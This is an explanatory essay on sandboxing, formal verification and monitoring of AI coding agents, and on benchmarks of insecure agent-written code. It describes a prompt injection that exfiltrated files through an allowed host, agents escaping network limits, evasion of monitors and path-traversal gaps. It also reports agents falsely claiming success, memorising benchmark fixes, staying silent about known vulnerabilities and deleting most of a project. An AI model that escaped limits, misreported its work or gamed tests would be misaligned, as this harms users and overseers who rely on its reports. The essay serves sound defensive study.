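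A run has no fixed length and the agent may do anything at each step, so nobody could check every possible run. A proof by induction only has to show that the limits hold at the start and that any single step, whatever the agent does, preserves them. The proof therefore also covers any sequence of actions a more capable agent might choose.

### The PocketFlow test

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a framework that its developer advertises as 100 lines long. An application in PocketFlow is a graph, and the framework moves from node to node according to the action each node returns. The version they verified has an interface with four kinds of action. The policy restricted file reads to files under the workspace root and tool calls to an allowlist, and it capped the number of steps.

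Language models wrote the formal descriptions and the proofs, and Dafny checked them. A model that can see the framework's code might write a specification that only restates what the code does and is therefore trivially true. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney withheld the code from the model when it wrote the safety property, which they call an information barrier. Three automatic tests followed. The specification had to parse and type-check, and the proof had to fail both when the pipeline removed the substance of its central invariant and when a model introduced a plausible error.

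The evaluation compared runs with and without the barrier for two applications, an agent that reads files and an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions, for four runs in total. Dafny completed every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the units of text that language models process.

In one of these successes, the proved property did not restrict which documents the document agent could read. The template for safety properties had a field for tool calls and required every recorded call to be on the allowlist. The agent recorded the documents it read in a different field, with a separate list of permitted documents. Without the barrier, the model identified the mismatch and left the field for tool calls empty throughout. Dafny then proved that every entry in an empty list was on the allowlist, and all three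 automatic tests passed. With the barrier, the model recorded document reads as tool calls, so the proof at least concerned the right operations, though under the wrong name. Moon and Varshney propose an additional check that each predicate applies to something that can occur.

A similar gap may exist in the rule about file reads. The published theorem requires each recorded path to satisfy `StartsWith` with respect to the workspace root, which appears to be a text comparison. The path `/work/pump/../../etc/passwd` starts with `/work/pump` but leads to the system's list of user accounts. Unless another component resolves the path first, a read could reach a file outside the workspace even if the proof is correct.

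### When the interface is a shell

The theorem concerns events in a mathematical model. To apply it to a deployed system, Moon and Varshney assume what they call effect exclusivity, meaning that every external effect available to the agent passes through the checked interface and appears in the model as an event. The theorem does not cover direct calls from Python to the operating system, kernel flaws or hardware faults. Claude Code as it normally runs would not satisfy the assumption, because hooks and local MCP servers act with the user's full access.

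The guarantee also depends on how much each action can do. If the interface offers "read this file" and "write this text to this file", the framework can check the path in each request. The paper says a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that the framework can guarantee whether the agent is allowed to call the shell, but not what the shell commands do.

The agent in the pump example has only one kind of action, "run this command", and the command can be any text. The framework can check that the action is a shell command and that the shell is permitted. It can't tell from `python3 test_dose.py` which files the script will write, so it can't decide at that point whether the command satisfies "no write outside `/work/pump`". It can still prove, roughly, that every command goes to the sandbox with the right policy attached. That proof would be useful, since some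 products offer many ways around the sandbox. But the three invariants would still depend on the kernel and the sandbox software, which Moon and Varshney describe as operationally audited rather than formally verified. The same limit applies to most agents that write software, because they have a general shell.

They advise designing narrow interfaces. For the pump, an engineer could replace the shell with three actions: read a file in the workspace, replace a file in the workspace, and run the tests. Running the tests still executes code that the agent wrote, so a sandbox has to contain that code.

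### Checking what a command does

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the shell and moves the check later. The system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its system calls, while a proxy holds any network requests. It translates the calls into a small vocabulary of abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload", and checks these against the policy. If the policy permits them, Tether applies the file changes and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

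In Tether, each file has a label that follows its data into other files. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the report now has the inventory's label. The rule works however many intermediate copies the agent makes. It refines the two-state automaton and, as Sistla and colleagues acknowledge, has the same limitation. It enforces a safety property on a single trace and can't guarantee the exact absence of information flow. If a script reads one file and writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them.

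Sistla and colleagues proved that seven invariants of their policy hold for abstract traces of any length. One is that data labelled secret never reaches a host that the policy doesn't classify as local. Another is that an agent can't gain privileges after exposure to sensitive or untrusted data. A language model helped find the proofs, but they are written in Lean, a programming language in which a small kernel checks every proof and rejects wrong ones.

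The proofs do not cover the translation from system calls to abstract actions. If Tether misses one way of copying a file, the copy lacks the original's label, and the theorem holds only for a trace that differs from what the agent did. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with randomly generated workflows and with an adversarial agent told to get past the monitor on ten tasks. In the earliest iteration, the agent's success rate was 40%. The agent's successes exposed gaps in the tracing, such as in its handling of hard links, which give one file two names. After repairs, the rate fell to 0%.

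They also replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). The classifier from Claude Code's auto mode caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. Seventeen of Tether's false alarms came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens secret files whether or not anyone wants their contents.

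The perfect score applies only to runs that were "in scope", meaning that Tether could trace and model every action, which excludes runs with background processes or databases. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so the false-alarm rate on unfamiliar work could well be higher. Still, the comparison shows that the classifier missed attacks hidden inside scripts, as one would expect, since it reads only the command.

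### Two narrower systems

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) covers structured tool calls but not a shell. In its running example, an agent may send Alice the public part of a private report once. A program written in Lean checks each call before the tool runs, tracking the sensitivity of each value, which call produced it and how many uses of each permission remain. Shivakumar and colleagues prove that no permitted external message contains data derived from a confidential source, except data that went through a trusted release step. The proof assumes that the application has classified its sources correctly and declared every dependency, and that the release step works correctly. In the example, a tool strips the private fields from the report, and its result is labeled "public" because the application declares it so. Any private data the tool misses would stay in the result under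 that label.

Their other theorems concern changes to a policy, which matter because permission lists rarely stay fixed. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of file B, a second allows a single deletion of file A, and the system uses the first match with capacity left. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. An agent that deletes A first now uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, which the old policy allowed. It can also delete A twice, which the old policy forbade. Agenra can certify that a revision keeps every previously permitted sequence of calls. In a test on 51 revisions that the researchers wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that kept those sequences and none of the other 30. The certificate doesn't show that the new policy is safe, since allowing a second message to Alice also preserves every old sequence.

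*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses formal methods more sparingly. A developer writes policies as logical formulas, for example that a downloaded script may never hold a permission the agent lacks. The Z3 solver then checks whether a configuration satisfies them. ClawLess converts the configuration into rules on system calls and includes a rule like the two-state automaton, which stops the agent from writing to outbound connections once it has read a sensitive file.

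Lu and colleagues describe these policies as "formally verified", but the verification covers only the configuration. They offer no proof that the conversion or the monitor is correct, and they report no tests. Their published handler for a read ends by checking the operation, with no indication of how a failed check stops it. It is therefore unclear whether the read is, in Basin and colleagues' terms, controllable at that point or only observable.

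### What each guarantee trusts

A system's trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a proved guarantee to hold once the system is in use. None of the trusted bases below includes the model, which is the main attraction of the approach.

| System | What a verifier or solver checks | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Containment verification on PocketFlow | Every action leads only to events that the policy permits | The policy, the match between modelled events and real effects, the code that converts the model's text into actions, and Dafny's verifier and compiler |
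| Tether | Seven invariants over abstract traces of any length | The operating system's kernel, the tracing and file layers, the network proxy, the translation into abstract actions, and Lean |
| Agenra | Decisions on tool calls, the origin of arguments, and policy revisions | The Python code around the Lean program, declarations about tools and sources, content scanners, and Lean's compiler and runtime |
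| ClawLess | Whether a configuration satisfies the stated policies | The software and hardware that implement it, which its designers assume to be free of vulnerabilities |

Lu and colleagues concede that, in practice, all software and hardware has vulnerabilities. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let a program gain privileges and became known in April 2026 after almost a decade. For the pump, such a flaw would violate priv(e) ⊆ priv(start) even if the policy contained no mistakes.

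The faults these researchers found in their own systems were also outside the proved parts. Tether's were in the translation of system calls, and PocketFlow's was in the choice of what to prove. This is some reason to expect that a verified monitor will fail mostly outside the proved parts, although four research systems from a single year are a small sample. It also suggests that testing is most useful there, since those failures usually have a specific cause that an engineer can repair.

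Even if repaired, these proofs would not cover the meaning of what an agent produces. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation from their guarantee because someone must interpret the output to judge these properties, and their method deliberately discards its meaning. Sistla and colleagues also report that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a language model to inspect content, so no formal monitor can handle them. Their example is an attack that maliciously changes code in a file the agent has permission to edit.

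## How can a run keep every rule and still lead to harm?

An agent can do harm despite its sandbox in three ways, each of which calls for a different remedy. It can break a rule, follow a badly written rule, or follow a sound rule but lead to damage later, somewhere the rule doesn't apply.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in internal tests got past the limits on their network access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, among others, denies that the incident shows containment to be inherently ineffective. On this view, the remedy for a broken rule is better enforcement that covers indirect ways out as well as direct ones.

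Claude Cowork's sandbox enforced its rule on network access, but the rule was the wrong one. In Anthropic's words, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Cowork can't work without Anthropic's own API, the interface through which programs use its services, so the list of allowed hosts has to include it. An outside party reported to Anthropic how data could leave that way. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to Anthropic with that key, which put them in the attacker's account. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the list.

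Anthropic fixed this with a stricter rule. A proxy inside the virtual machine now passes a request to the API only if the request carries that machine's own session token. A rule could fix this because the harmful upload used a different key from a legitimate one, and a proxy can check the key.

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a rule is right when the policy in ordinary language and the formal policy the machine enforces agree on every decision, in every state the system can reach. In Cowork, people presumably wanted something like "don't send the user's files to strangers", but the machine enforced "connect only to listed hosts", which allowed this upload. Because ordinary language is ambiguous, any automatic test of such agreement will be probabilistic, and the paper treats the problem as open.

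The infusion-pump job illustrates the remaining possibility, where the rules hold, nobody would want to change them, and a patient gets hurt anyway.

### Two runs that write the same file

The engineer asked the agent to repair `dose.py`, which computes the pump's rate and crashes on a weight with a decimal point. A model's replies vary, so suppose the agent does the job in two separate runs that start from the same files. In run A, it fixes the crash and leaves the formula alone:

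```python
rate = dose * weight * 60 / concentration
```

In run B, it fixes the crash equally well. But it also wrongly assumes that doses arrive in milligrams, so it adds a conversion to micrograms:

```python
rate = dose * 1000 * weight * 60 / concentration
```

The doses were already in micrograms, so every rate is now a thousand times too high. For a dose of 5, a weight of 70 and a concentration of 2,000, the program returns 10,500 millilitres per hour instead of 10.5. The agent's tests don't catch the error because it calculated the expected answers from the same assumption. In both runs, the tests pass and the agent correctly reports that it has fixed the crash.

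Leaving out reads, which the invariants ignore, both runs come down to the same operations:

```
write   /work/pump/dose.py
write   /work/pump/test_dose.py
run     python3 test_dose.py
```

Neither run opens a connection or gains a privilege. For an event e, let v(e) be everything about it that a rule on paths, hosts and privileges can use: the kind of operation, the path, the host if there is one, and the privileges of the process. For a trace t, let v(t) be the sequence of these values. Any rule of this type is a function g that takes v(t) and returns "accept" or "reject". Since v(A) = v(B), it follows that

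g(v(A)) = g(v(B))

for every g. The rule accepts both runs or rejects both.

The argument also covers rules that depend on earlier actions, such as the ban on network sends after reading a secret file, and rules nobody has thought of yet. Tether's labels don't help either, because data moves between the same files in both runs.

Stricter rules don't separate the two runs either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as an advantage of explicit policies that narrowing the permitted actions never allows anything the policy used to forbid. That holds here, but if the engineer narrows the writable area from all of `/work/pump` to the two files the agent needs, the policy still accepts both runs. If she also forbids writes to `dose.py`, it rejects both, and nobody can repair the program.

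Two real runs are unlikely to match call for call, since an agent might read a file twice in one and once in the other, but that doesn't weaken the argument much. If we replace the harmful bytes in any run that writes a harmful file with correct ones, we get a run that could have happened, with the same paths, hosts and privileges throughout.

### Letting the rules inspect the file

The obvious fix is to base the rules on the file's contents as well. The full traces of runs A and B differ in the bytes that the agent wrote to `dose.py`, and a monitor can read those bytes before it allows the write.

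A rule could reject any version of `dose.py` that contains `* 1000`, but it would check the program's text rather than its result, which is what matters to the hospital. An agent with the same wrong assumption might write `60000` in place of `60`, or divide the concentration by a thousand, and the rule would accept either version. It would also reject a correct program that multiplies by 1,000 for a good reason, such as converting a concentration from milligrams to micrograms.

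No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it follows a given rule about what programs compute, unless all programs follow the rule or none do. This is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951.

The proof is short enough to give for the pump. Suppose somebody had written a checker that takes any program and always answers correctly whether it computes the right pump rate. Now take any program a and any input i, and build a new program t:

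```
t(dose, weight, concentration):
    run a on input i and ignore the result
    return dose * weight * 60 / concentration
```

If program a eventually stops on input i, t goes on to compute the right rate, but if a runs forever, t never returns anything. The checker's answer about t would therefore reveal whether a stops on i. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program and input, so the checker can't exist.

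*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), by Alfonseca and colleagues, uses the same construction for harm itself. Its program `HaltHarm` runs another program and then calls a procedure that harms humans. If the other program is harmless, `HaltHarm` does harm only if that program stops, so a general test for harmful programs would again solve Turing's problem. The paper concludes that the problem of containing a superintelligent machine is incomputable. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) classes this result as a corollary of Rice's theorem. It also mentions an extension to robots, which rules out a general method of verifying during operation that a robot behaves ethically and legally.

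These results limit checking less than they may seem to. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is otherwise pessimistic about confining powerful systems, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues' proof works "only for arbitrary programs". The engineer has one particular file, and its formula is a line of arithmetic that a verifier could compare with the formula she wants. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out. It also leaves her free to use a checker that rejects every program it can't settle, even though some of those will be correct, or to require the agent to write in a restricted language or supply a proof with the code.

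Even for the sandbox's own rules, no algorithm can determine in advance whether an arbitrary script will ever write outside `/work/pump`. The kernel still enforces the workspace rule on every script, because it only has to refuse the write when the script attempts it.

So undecidability alone can't explain why harm gets past a sandbox that stops forbidden writes. Where the harm happens matters more. Here, the harm is a drug entering a vein at the wrong rate. No monitor in the sandbox can observe or block that, because it happens on a hospital ward, perhaps weeks after the engineer has deleted the sandbox.

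### The patient, the bag and the pump

A checker with unlimited computing power could work out everything `dose.py` would ever return, but it would still lack some of the facts that determine whether harm results.

Suppose the hospital's pumps reject any rate above 1,000 millilitres per hour. A nurse who uses the file from run B and enters the figures for the 70-kilogram adult gets a rate of 10,500. The pump rejects it, and someone starts looking for the mistake. For a one-kilogram newborn at the same dose and concentration, the file gives 150 instead of the correct 0.15. The pump accepts that rate, which could kill the child.

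The trace of run B is the same for the newborn and the adult. It determines the contents of the file, but harm also depends on the circumstances in which people use the file. So no function of the trace can return "harmful" for the newborn and "harmless" for the adult.

A correct file can also lead to harm. As Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* explains, a pump delivers an overdose if the programmed concentration is lower than the actual concentration in the bag. If the bag contains 4,000 micrograms per millilitre and the nurse enters 2,000, the program from run A returns 10.5, which is correct for the number entered, and the patient gets twice the intended dose.

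The correct unit depends on the hospital's order form. If the form gave doses in milligrams, run B's program would be correct and run A's would deliver a thousandth of the intended dose. The files in `/work/pump` might not record which unit the form uses.

A real ordering system had a fault of this kind in 2019. MDLinx's *Top 10 medication errors and hazards, according to medication safety group* reports that a two-year-old nearly received a thousand times the proper dose of zinc. A physician meant to prescribe 700 micrograms, but the electronic template for intravenous feeding was set to milligrams, and the physician couldn't have changed the unit even after noticing it. The software gave no warning, but a pharmacist noticed the large dose and questioned the order.

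The size of an error is also a poor guide to the harm it causes. ISMP Canada (2021), a medication-safety organisation, describes an order for the painkiller hydromorphone in milligrams per hour that someone programmed into a pump as millilitres per hour. The patient received ten times the intended dose and died. NursingCenter (2018) describes a pump that gave the hourly dose every minute for several hours. It ran at 148 millilitres per hour instead of 2.5, about sixty times the intended rate, but the patient was not harmed. A rule that flagged only errors above some fixed multiple could have missed the fatal error.

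Hospitals have enforceable rules about doses. Many infusion pumps contain a drug library, which is a set of limits for each drug. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 63* describes the library as a way to limit the potential for dosing errors. The limits work because someone who knows the drugs and the patients has set them, and because the pump applies them just before delivering the drug.

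Dosing limits also have to suit the patients. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, a study of dosing limits for a neonatal intensive care unit, examined 21 reports of medication errors in the unit. Fifteen of the errors led to an overdose. In one, the order was for 0.03 millilitres per hour of norepinephrine and the pump was running at 0.3, a rate that a limit meant for adults would be unlikely to flag. Staff can also bypass the drug library. The Joint Commission gives the example of a health worker who programmed an infusion outside the library and entered the wrong flow rate, which seriously injured the patient.

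To write a rule like this into the agent's specification, the engineer would need a world model that includes patients, bags and pumps. File and network rules were attractive largely because the engineer could write them without one.

### Ordinary routes out of the sandbox

The file from run B harms nobody while it stays in `/work/pump`, but someone will move it out to use it, because the purpose of the run was to produce that file.

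Most code leaves the sandbox when a person accepts it. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), a safety report on the cloud version of Codex, describes the usual procedure. The agent works in a container without internet access. When it finishes, the user gets a diff showing the changed lines, which they can turn into a pull request (a proposal to merge the changes into a shared project) or copy to their own machine. Either way, the user moves the code out of the container, and the agent never makes a connection.

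In February 2026, a merged change of this sort led to financial losses at Moonwell, a lending platform that runs on blockchains. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that a contributor had submitted the code with Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. The code was for an oracle, a component that supplies the lending program with prices. To price a token called cbETH in dollars, the oracle needed to multiply the token's value in ether, another cryptocurrency, by the dollar value of ether. It used only the first number, so it reported about $1.12 for a token worth roughly $2,200.

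The cbETH that borrowers had pledged as collateral suddenly appeared almost worthless. They lost 1,096 cbETH in forced liquidations, and the platform was left with $1.78 million of bad debt. Moonwell's monitoring detected the discrepancy, but liquidations continued because correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period of five days.

The report doesn't establish how much of the mistake was Claude's and how much was the contributor's. One commentator it quotes, Mikko Ohtamaa, thought an automated test should have caught the mistake, whoever made it. No permission policy could have blocked it, because those policies control operations on files and hosts, and the mistake was a missing multiplication.

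Build and configuration files often leave the sandbox with the code. A build file contains the commands that compile, test or install a program, and a build server may run them with credentials the agent never had. Configuration files can start programs too. NVIDIA warns that one poisoned hook configuration in a shared repository can affect everyone who clones (copies) it.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented. The most direct one could affect a developer who cloned a project to review a change, if the project's settings defined a hook. Claude Code read those settings at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so the hook ran immediately. Anthropic fixed this by delaying reading the settings until the user has agreed. In the reports, an attacker had written the settings,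 but an agent that can write to a project's settings could create the same file.

Agents also choose dependencies, which are libraries written by other people that a program needs. An agent can add one by writing its name in a list in the workspace, which is a permitted write and needs no network connection. A machine with network access downloads the library later. In the cloud version of Codex that OpenAI described in 2025, this could have happened at the start of the next session, because the container had network access while it installed the project's dependencies and lost it just before the model started work. The agent can therefore bring in a malicious library without connecting to the network itself.

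An agent can do harm by changing only files inside the workspace, because the user's own tools run some of those files. OpenAI gives the example of a formatter, a program that tidies source code, installed inside the project folder. An agent could alter the formatter, and the alteration might not appear in the list of changes because Git often ignores the folder where such programs are installed. If the user's editor runs the formatter whenever a file is saved, the altered code will run outside the sandbox the next time the user saves something. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites several reports of agents that used their access to a project to change the editor's security settings.

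A policy can close some of these routes by making the editor's settings and installed tools read-only, as Codex already does with `.git` and `.codex`. But an agent that has to install or update a tool will then fail. These routes are closer to the Cowork case, where somebody could write a better rule. No such rule can protect `dose.py`, because the engineer asked the agent to change it.

### Who is responsible for the output

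The developers of these products say fairly openly that the limits don't cover this. OpenAI's system card lists four risks specific to Codex:

- a user asks for something harmful, such as malicious software;
- the agent makes a mistake in its code;
- the agent claims to have completed a task when it hasn't;
- hidden instructions in something the agent reads lead it to act against the user's wishes.

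Under mistakes, the card lists "buggy or insecure code" and adds that others would be possible without the sandbox, such as accidentally destroying data in a remote database. The sandbox guards against those other mistakes, but the agent can still write faulty code. OpenAI relies on the user to catch it, and the user can review the diff and a log of the agent's actions before accepting the change.

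The card lists sandbox measures for three of the four risks, but none for false claims of success. In OpenAI's early tests, the agent often claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as modifying code that didn't exist. In artificial test cases, training increased how often the agent correctly said it couldn't complete the task, from 15% to 85%. A false report breaks no rule about files, hosts or privileges, but a user who believes it may deploy a program that is still broken.

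The card's treatment of hidden instructions has a similar gap. It says they could lead to leaked data, destroyed data or harmful code changes, such as a backdoor (a concealed way into a system). It explains how cutting off the network helps prevent leaks and damage to remote data, but doesn't claim that this helps prevent a backdoor in code that the user asked for. The remaining defences are the user's review and the model's training, which led it to ignore 98% of the injected instructions in OpenAI's own test.

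In its November 2026 article on the sandbox, OpenAI wrote that the default limits prevent a large class of bad behaviour "but harmful actions are still possible". OpenAI relies on training and alignment to make the model use its access as the user intends. Preventing these remaining harmful actions therefore depends on trusting the model, which the sandbox was supposed to make unnecessary.

NVIDIA's guidance leaves faulty output entirely to the user, which is odd given the main threat it describes, hidden instructions in material the agent reads. NVIDIA's controls only address instructions that make the agent send files to an attacker, but hidden instructions can just as easily make it write a bad file.

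A narrow scope is reasonable for a guide to sandboxing, and users know more than NVIDIA about what they want the code for. But in the pump example, the user is an engineer who asked for help with a crash, while the person at risk is a patient who had no part in choosing the agent. Lampson's customer at least had the incorrect outputs as evidence of a problem, but in a hospital the first evidence may be the patient's reaction to the drug.

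### What the limits still cap

Defenders of sandboxes can reply that sandboxes are meant to limit damage, not to guarantee correct output. Anthropic describes the aim as capping the "blast radius", the amount of damage an agent could do if something went wrong. Even in run B, the limits prevented much of the possible damage. The agent couldn't send out patient records, alter another program or contact a pump over the hospital's network, and its mistake stayed in one file until someone took that file out of the sandbox.

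This delay is valuable because it lets a person inspect many of the agent's mistakes before they reach the outside world. An agent without limits could accidentally delete a database before anyone had a chance to look. However, the formatter example shows that even with limits, a tool may act before anyone looks.

The limits give less protection to anything the agent has permission to change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that a sandbox "only limits the blast radius", because agents can still delete the project files they can write to. It cites a report that a user of the coding editor Cursor turned off delete protection so the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Backups can restore deleted files but can't undo physical harm such as an overdose.

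Anthropic also argues that a tight boundary lets people relax their oversight, even letting an agent run unattended without asking for approval at each step. This makes sense for direct damage, since the boundary holds whether or not anyone is watching. But relaxing the inspection of output would be a mistake, because runs A and B both stay inside the boundary, and only a person or tool that examines `dose.py` can tell them apart.

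The cap also applies only to access. By that measure, the pump job is about as safe as an agent's work can be, because the agent has one writable folder, no network access and no new privileges. But the policy doesn't limit how many pumps the hospital loads the file onto or how many other hospitals it shares the file with.

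## How often does code written by agents carry serious faults?

The mistake in run B is invented, so it can't show how often agents deliver dangerous code that passes their own tests. Researchers have measured something close to this for vulnerabilities, which are faults an attacker can use to make a program do something its owner doesn't want. They give an agent a programming job, run the finished code against tests the agent never saw, and then attack the code.

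### Rebuilding features that people once got wrong

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from vulnerabilities that programmers had already fixed in open-source projects. They started with over 20,000 fixes and kept suitable Python ones that came with new tests. For each of the final 186 tasks, they went back to the version just before the fix, removed the vulnerable feature and asked an agent to write it again. The request described what the feature should do and didn't mention the vulnerability.

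Each task has functional tests, which check that the feature works, and security tests, which check for the old vulnerability. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both. They also checked the security tests by hand and rewrote those that accepted only one particular repair.

The study tested four models in three agent frameworks. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent framework wrote working features most often, in 57% of tasks. Its code was both working and secure in only 11.8% of tasks, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. No combination of model and framework produced code that was both working and secure in more than 12.9% of tasks.

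Those models date from 2025. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer ones, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 450 tasks in seven programming languages. Each of 150 vulnerabilities is the basis for three tasks, in which the agent rewrites a function, a whole file or a large part of the project. The security tests check for faults by attacking the running program. The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but it was both working and secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%, the highest figure being Claude Fable 5's. For 252 of the tasks, no model produced code that was both working and secure.

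The joint score was no lower when agents wrote large parts of a project than when they wrote single functions. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the vulnerable original, while an agent building a whole module chooses its own checks.

In BaxBench, a model writes the server side of a small web application from scratch, and human experts have prepared tests and attacks for each of the 28 applications. In *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), von Arx, Mündler and colleagues used language models to prepare the tests and attacks, and added 40 applications. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the best scores on both sets. On the original applications, 81% of its programs worked and 60% were also secure, compared with 83% and 36% on the new ones. These figures are for models without an agent framework. Adding one on the original set helped slightly but still left a gap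 between the share of programs that worked and the share that were also secure.

The same project shows how much a security score depends on the attacks used. Von Arx and colleagues ran both the experts' attacks and the automated ones on the same programs for the original 28 applications. The automated attacks flagged more than twice as many programs as insecure, and a manual audit of all 71 found only one that was unsound. In these studies, "secure" means that the attacks that were tried did not work, so the true share of secure code is probably lower than reported.

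Functional failures also matter for the pump, because run B's unit error does harm without an attacker. In tests by Wu and colleagues, agents failed to produce code that passed the hidden functional tests on 9% to 26% of tasks, even though they could build and test their work first. Some of those attempts were unfinished or refused rather than wrong. But the agents had detailed specifications (about 250 lines for a single-function task), while the engineer's request for `dose.py` was much shorter and may not have mentioned units.

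### Why working code can be insecure

A functional test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. SusVibes has an average of 67 such tests per task, but an attacker can choose an input that none of them covers.

One task in *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is to write the part of an image library that reads the width and height of a GIF. The request doesn't mention that either could be zero, since no ordinary image has zero width. But a file can specify a width of zero, and the library later divides by that number. Code from GPT-5.4 passed every functional test but failed when the researchers supplied a zero-width GIF. Anyone who can send an image to a program that uses this code could crash it.

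One line that rejects a zero fixes the fault, and other image readers in the same library already had that check. When the researchers included one of those readers in the prompt, GPT-5.4 copied the check and its code was secure in every run.

Other faults are harder to avoid because the correct behaviour depends on a decision that the request doesn't state. Wu and colleagues found that agents did best at memory safety, where the defence is usually a local check, such as whether an index is within range. Even there, the average joint score was 34.3%. It was 2.4% for tasks where an attacker could make a server send requests to addresses it should refuse, and 0.7% for tasks where a program could reveal information it should withhold. The agent cannot tell from the code which data a user may see, just as the agent in `/work/pump` may have no file that records which unit the order form uses.

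Reminding models about security prevents some of these faults. Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities and ran four of the models again. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two others gained more than 15 points, while the code worked about as often as before. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one point. The scores for withholding data and refusing addresses stayed very low. A user who knows to ask for security can therefore get considerably better code, but most of it still failed on these tasks.

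### Copying old vulnerabilities

An agent working in a large project reads some of the existing code before writing its own, which can expose it to the project's mistakes as well as its safeguards. Yu and colleagues analysed 1,305 agent runs and found that the agents came across the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of them. In a separate experiment, they added one vulnerable example to the prompt, and the share of code that worked but was open to attack rose by 6.3 percentage points, even though the prompt also contained the safeguard.

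In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 pairs of tasks made from real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair involve the same job, but similar code elsewhere in the project is secure in one and vulnerable in the other. A solution counted as secure if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original vulnerability no longer did so.

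All five models produced a smaller share of secure solutions in the vulnerable projects, with drops of 25 to 49 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. A warning not to copy bugs reduced the difference for every model but never removed it. With only 20 pairs, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The agents usually had the knowledge they needed. Sun and colleagues went back to three of the models after they had written vulnerable code and asked whether it contained any bugs. The models identified the specific vulnerability in 64% to 76% of cases. Without that question they rarely mentioned it. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the vulnerability in 11.8% of its final messages about vulnerable code, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three models never did. So an engineer who reads only the agent's closing report will seldom learn of the problem. (Whether people find such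 faults by reading the code itself is a separate question.)

The containers in this experiment had no network access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the project's original source code in half of its runs, and every attempt failed. It still wrote the vulnerable code, because the example it followed was already in the workspace.

Sun and colleagues worry that each copied vulnerability becomes another example for the next agent to follow, making a project steadily less secure. This prediction is plausible, but their experiments cover only a single contribution and so don't test it. The experiments also leave out faults planted on purpose, and none of the rates in these studies measures how often an attacker or a misbehaving model might plant one, or how well tests would catch it.

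### Do newer models do better?

The best evidence comes from running successive models on the same tasks. Between February and May 2026, the security company Endor Labs tested 21 combinations of agent and model on 200 SusVibes tasks. In its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 in the coding editor Cursor has the highest joint score, 24.0%, and its code worked in 84.9% of tasks. The following table shows the results for Anthropic's models in Claude Code. The last column divides the joint score by the share of tasks in which the code worked.

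| Model | Worked | Worked and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |

Newer models do better, but much of the early improvement came from writing more code that worked. Among working solutions, the share that were secure barely changed until Opus 4.7. The small drop from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 is probably random variation. When Endor Labs repeated runs on a sample of 20 tasks for its *Agent Security League*, the joint score varied with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points.

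Endor Labs sells a security product for coding agents, so it has an interest in low scores, but its corrections suggest that uncorrected scores would be too high. In *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 in Claude Code first scored 23.5% on the joint measure. The score fell to 14.5% after the company looked for copied or remembered solutions and changed how it counted security tests. In 137 of the 182 confirmed cases of what the company calls cheating, the model had remembered the solution. In some of these, it reproduced long comments from the published fix word for word.

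An agent working on the hospital's `dose.py` could not rely on remembering a published fix, because the file is private and nobody has published one. Scores on well-known open-source code may therefore overstate how secure an agent's work would be on private code, though none of these studies measures the difference.

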